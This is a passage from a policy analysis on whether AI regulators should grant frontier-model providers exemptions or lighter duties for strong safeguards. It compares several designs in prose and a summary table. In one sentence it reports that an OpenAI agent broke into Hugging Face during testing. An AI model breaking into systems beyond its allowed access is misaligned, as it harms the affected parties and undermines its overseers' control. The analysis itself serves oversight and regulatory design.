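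An AI law could use the same idea. It could excuse a provider from writing a full public report about an attack that its filter blocked, but still require it to report any attack that succeeded, so that the regulator would learn about the filter's failures.

Waiving paperwork saves the provider €10 million in the example, and it is fairly safe as long as the regulator can do without the documents. Some documents only repeat information that the regulator already has, but others are the only record of how the provider tested its filter. Before waiving a report, a regulator should check what information it would lose.

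Waiving outside audits as well would double the saving to €20 million, but the design would then fail the evidence test because the provider's own tests would determine whether anyone else examined the model. Part of the Code's relief fails for the same reason. The provider's staff would also know that a bad result would cost their employer money.

In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They welcomed AI companies' voluntary commitments to transparency but argued that the companies decide how far such commitments go. They wrote that auditing "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". Their reasoning also applies to waivers for well-protected models, though the letter isn't about them. If good results excuse a company from audits, the company has more control over when outsiders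 can look. Shorter or less frequent audits would avoid this and still save money.

### Safeguards as the price of release

Safeguards can also determine whether a provider may release its model, as in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy published in December 2023. OpenAI rated each model's risk before and after mitigation as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the score after mitigation was medium or lower in every area. The framework called for stronger security if a model scored high before mitigation.

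If OpenAI had based both its release and security decisions on the score with safeguards, a good filter would have excused it from protecting the model's weights. Suppose a model scores 40 without its safeguards and 4 with them. The 4 is relevant to release because customers will use the model with its filter on, but the 40 is relevant to security because a thief would get the model without its filter.

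In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the two scores with capability thresholds called High and Critical. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The company assesses the safeguards separately, so they cannot lower the capability rating. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It released the system with additional safeguards, and the rating stayed the same after release.

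OpenAI wrote this policy and can change it. The 2025 version allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promises to announce this and to remain more protective than the competitor. If the requirements were set by law, OpenAI could not choose to relax them.

Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December 2026.

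A third bill, the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators inside the companies test models before both internal and public use, and models would have to meet government standards. Celeste Maloy, its Republican backer, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

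In *Check Before Launch*, the Washington think tank Third Way describes government testing by CAISI and testing by licensed private assessors as two of the strongest options. It considers government testing more straightforward because the roles are already familiar. CAISI would also have no clients to please, but it might struggle to hire enough testers. Private assessors could expand faster but would depend on fees from the companies they judge.

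The United States already has something like release permission in practice. In 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had since given the company "the green light for a broad launch". The think tank sees this as formalising government approval for frontier releases. It is unclear how much OpenAI's safeguards contributed to the decision.

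Release permission passes the stability test because the model is in the class both before and after approval. It passes the return test only if it lapses, or at least comes up for review, when a safeguard weakens. If approval happened only once, the provider could show a risk of 4 on launch day and loosen its filter a month later.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a drafter could overlook the removal of a safeguard. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer must publish a new report when it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a significant deployment change that calls for a new risk assessment. The examples are allowing a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding a feature, all of which give users something new. Switching off a filter probably qualifies too, but the bill doesn't list it, and officials would have 180 days after enactment to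 write the detailed criteria. A licensing law should list the removal of a safeguard.

Release permission doesn't reduce the €100 million compliance bill, and a provider that could previously release its model without asking anyone is worse off. But compared with a ban on dangerous models, permission is worth a great deal, because the provider can sell its product. It also gives a careful provider an advantage over a careless one, whose model has to wait. It doesn't address risks that arise before release, such as when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during testing, unless the law also covers internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would.

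### Credit for extra measures

A regulator could also give credit only for measures that go beyond what the law requires. Suppose the required safeguards bring the risk from 40 to 4, and the provider adds a second filter that brings it down to 1. In return, the regulator waives documentation requirements that cost €10 million to meet. If the provider later removes the second filter, the risk returns to 4 and the documentation requirements apply again.

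This design fails more safely than the others. Even if the provider secretly removes the extra filter, the required safeguards still hold the risk at 4, well below the threshold of 10. But the relief is small and may not cover the cost of the extra filter. If the filter costs €12 million a year, the provider loses €2 million a year by taking part, which is worthwhile only if it values the lower risk for other reasons.

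It can also be hard to tell whether the extra measure works. Suppose a risk of 4 means 4 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, and a risk of 1 means 1. If outside testers make 1,000 attempts, a provider with only the required safeguards would record one success or none about 9% of the time, and could get credit it had not earned. With 3,000 attempts, its chance of recording three successes or fewer, and so looking as good as the better-protected model, falls to about 0.2%. These figures assume the testers use the same attacks as real users, which becomes less likely as attackers invent new ones.

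The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as extra. Where the law expects state-of-the-art methods, as EU law often does, a filter that exceeds the requirements when a provider adopts it may be required within months. The provider would then lose its credit without having changed anything. Regulators could guarantee the credit for a year or two, but providers would still have a reason to lobby for a low baseline.

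The EPA's Performance Track programme, which ran from 2000 to 2009, gave facilities lower priority for routine inspections if they had good compliance records and promised further environmental improvements. In 2007 the agency's inspector general found that few of the members it sampled had met all of their commitments. The programme granted relief in exchange for promises, and that relief reduced the inspections that might have tested those promises. An AI regulator should grant relief only after outsiders have confirmed the extra protection, and should keep testing it afterwards.

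### Credit for lost capability

Regulators could also ignore safeguards and exempt only models that have lasting gaps in their capabilities. If a provider removed so much dangerous knowledge that its model posed a risk of 8 even with no safeguards, the model would stay below the threshold even if the provider dropped its filter, so the provider could save the full €100 million. The original exemption in California's SB 1047 worked roughly like this.

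The regulator would need outsiders to test the model with its safeguards off and to try to restore the missing capability by retraining the model. The provider would also have to report any later training, because it may still have the data it removed. With those two conditions, the design passes all four tests. Reporting retraining is a small burden, and the regulator can check it more easily than a filter's daily performance.

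However, few leading models would qualify. Moonshot's removal of security data cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate on a hacking test by only about a tenth. If risk fell in the same proportion, A would drop from 40 to about 36, but the provider in the example needs a reduction of more than 75% to get below 10. Risk may not follow test scores so closely, but a provider that wants a broadly capable model will seldom be able to reduce risk this much. The design gives the most relief to the models that need the least supervision, which is reasonable but does not help the provider in the opening case.

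### How the designs compare

The table shows how each design does on the four tests, with the outright exemption for comparison. Waivers have two rows because the results for paperwork and outside audits are so different. The savings are based on the invented compliance bill of €100 million.

| Design | Stability | Evidence | Return | Relief | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright exemption | Fails | Fails | Only if someone measures the higher risk | Up to €100 million | The provider drops its safeguards |
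| Conditional exemption | Passes | Passes if outside tests and incident reports continue | Passes if the regulator notices a breach | €20 million | Penalties are too small, or the filter runs but no longer works |
| Duties scaled to residual risk | Passes | Passes with a minimum frequency of tests | Passes | €15 million | The scaling extends to the safeguards themselves |
| Permission to release | Passes | Passes if tests continue after release | Passes only if permission can lapse | The right to sell, but no lower costs | The regulator checks only once |
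| Waiver of paperwork | Passes | Passes if the regulator has the same facts elsewhere | Passes | €10 million | The waiver spreads to reports that matter |
| Waiver of paperwork and outside audits | Passes | Fails | Doubtful, since only the provider may know | €20 million | The provider's own tests miss a weakness |
| Credit for extra measures | Passes | Passes if outsiders confirm them | Passes | Up to €10 million, less the cost of the measures | Nobody can agree what counts as extra |
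| Credit for lost capability | Passes | Passes if testers try to restore the capability | Passes if the provider has to report retraining | Up to €100 million | Few leading models qualify |
| Time-limited relief alone | Fails | Fails between renewals | Only on the expiry date | Most of €100 million | The provider drops its safeguards between renewals |

Six of the designs can avoid the circularity. One gives credit for lost capability, which removes the need for safeguards but excludes most leading models. The other five keep the required safeguards in place, so the provider is never free of them. An expiry date can strengthen any of these designs but cannot replace the conditions that make them work.

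Every version that works also keeps the outside tests and incident reports in some form. In the example, these cost €20 million and the safeguards cost €60 million, which leaves about €20 million a year in costs that a regulator could remove for a provider whose model would still be dangerous without its safeguards. The regulator could remove somewhat more by requiring outside tests less often, but it would then learn about failures later.

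### Designation under another name

The main objection to a conditional exemption is that lawmakers are still regulating the model while claiming not to. The exempt provider has to run its filter, guard its weights, admit testers and report failures, and its other duties return if it breaks the terms. A designated provider has to do almost the same things.

The label "exempt" could also mislead customers, who may think the regulator considers the model harmless when it has only found that the safeguards work. The regulator may also lose powers. If the law lets it demand documents or order tests only for models in the class, it has to write each of those powers into the permit, and a company's lawyers will look for any it left out.

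Supporters of the exemption can reply that lower costs are a real benefit, whatever the arrangement is called. The provider in the example saves €20 million, half of what it spends on compliance apart from the safeguards. For a company some way behind the leaders, that could pay for a good deal of research. The exemption also gives companies a reason to build strong safeguards early, as long as qualifying costs less than they would save.

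The objection describes the exemption correctly, but that is no reason to reject the exemption. The exemption is stable because most of the regulation still applies, and one that freed the provider from regulation would fail in the same way as the outright exemption. The reply is also correct that the saving is real.

But a provider can save the same €20 million while staying in the class if the regulator can waive its formal evaluations and general documentation. Nobody then has to negotiate a permit or rebuild the regulator's powers. The conditional exemption has a clear advantage only when the regulator can't adjust the duties that the law attaches to the class. American air-pollution law is somewhat like this, because a major source has to meet the whole standard for its industry, so a plant that wants lighter treatment has to leave the class.

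The EU AI Act is more flexible. Article 55 states its four duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice already lets providers match the detail of their work to the risk. By revising the Code or its own guidance, the Commission could allow shorter reports from providers with strong safeguards while keeping their models in the class. To offer a conditional exemption, it would have to drop its position that mitigations are not grounds for leaving the class, and perhaps ask legislators to amend the Act.
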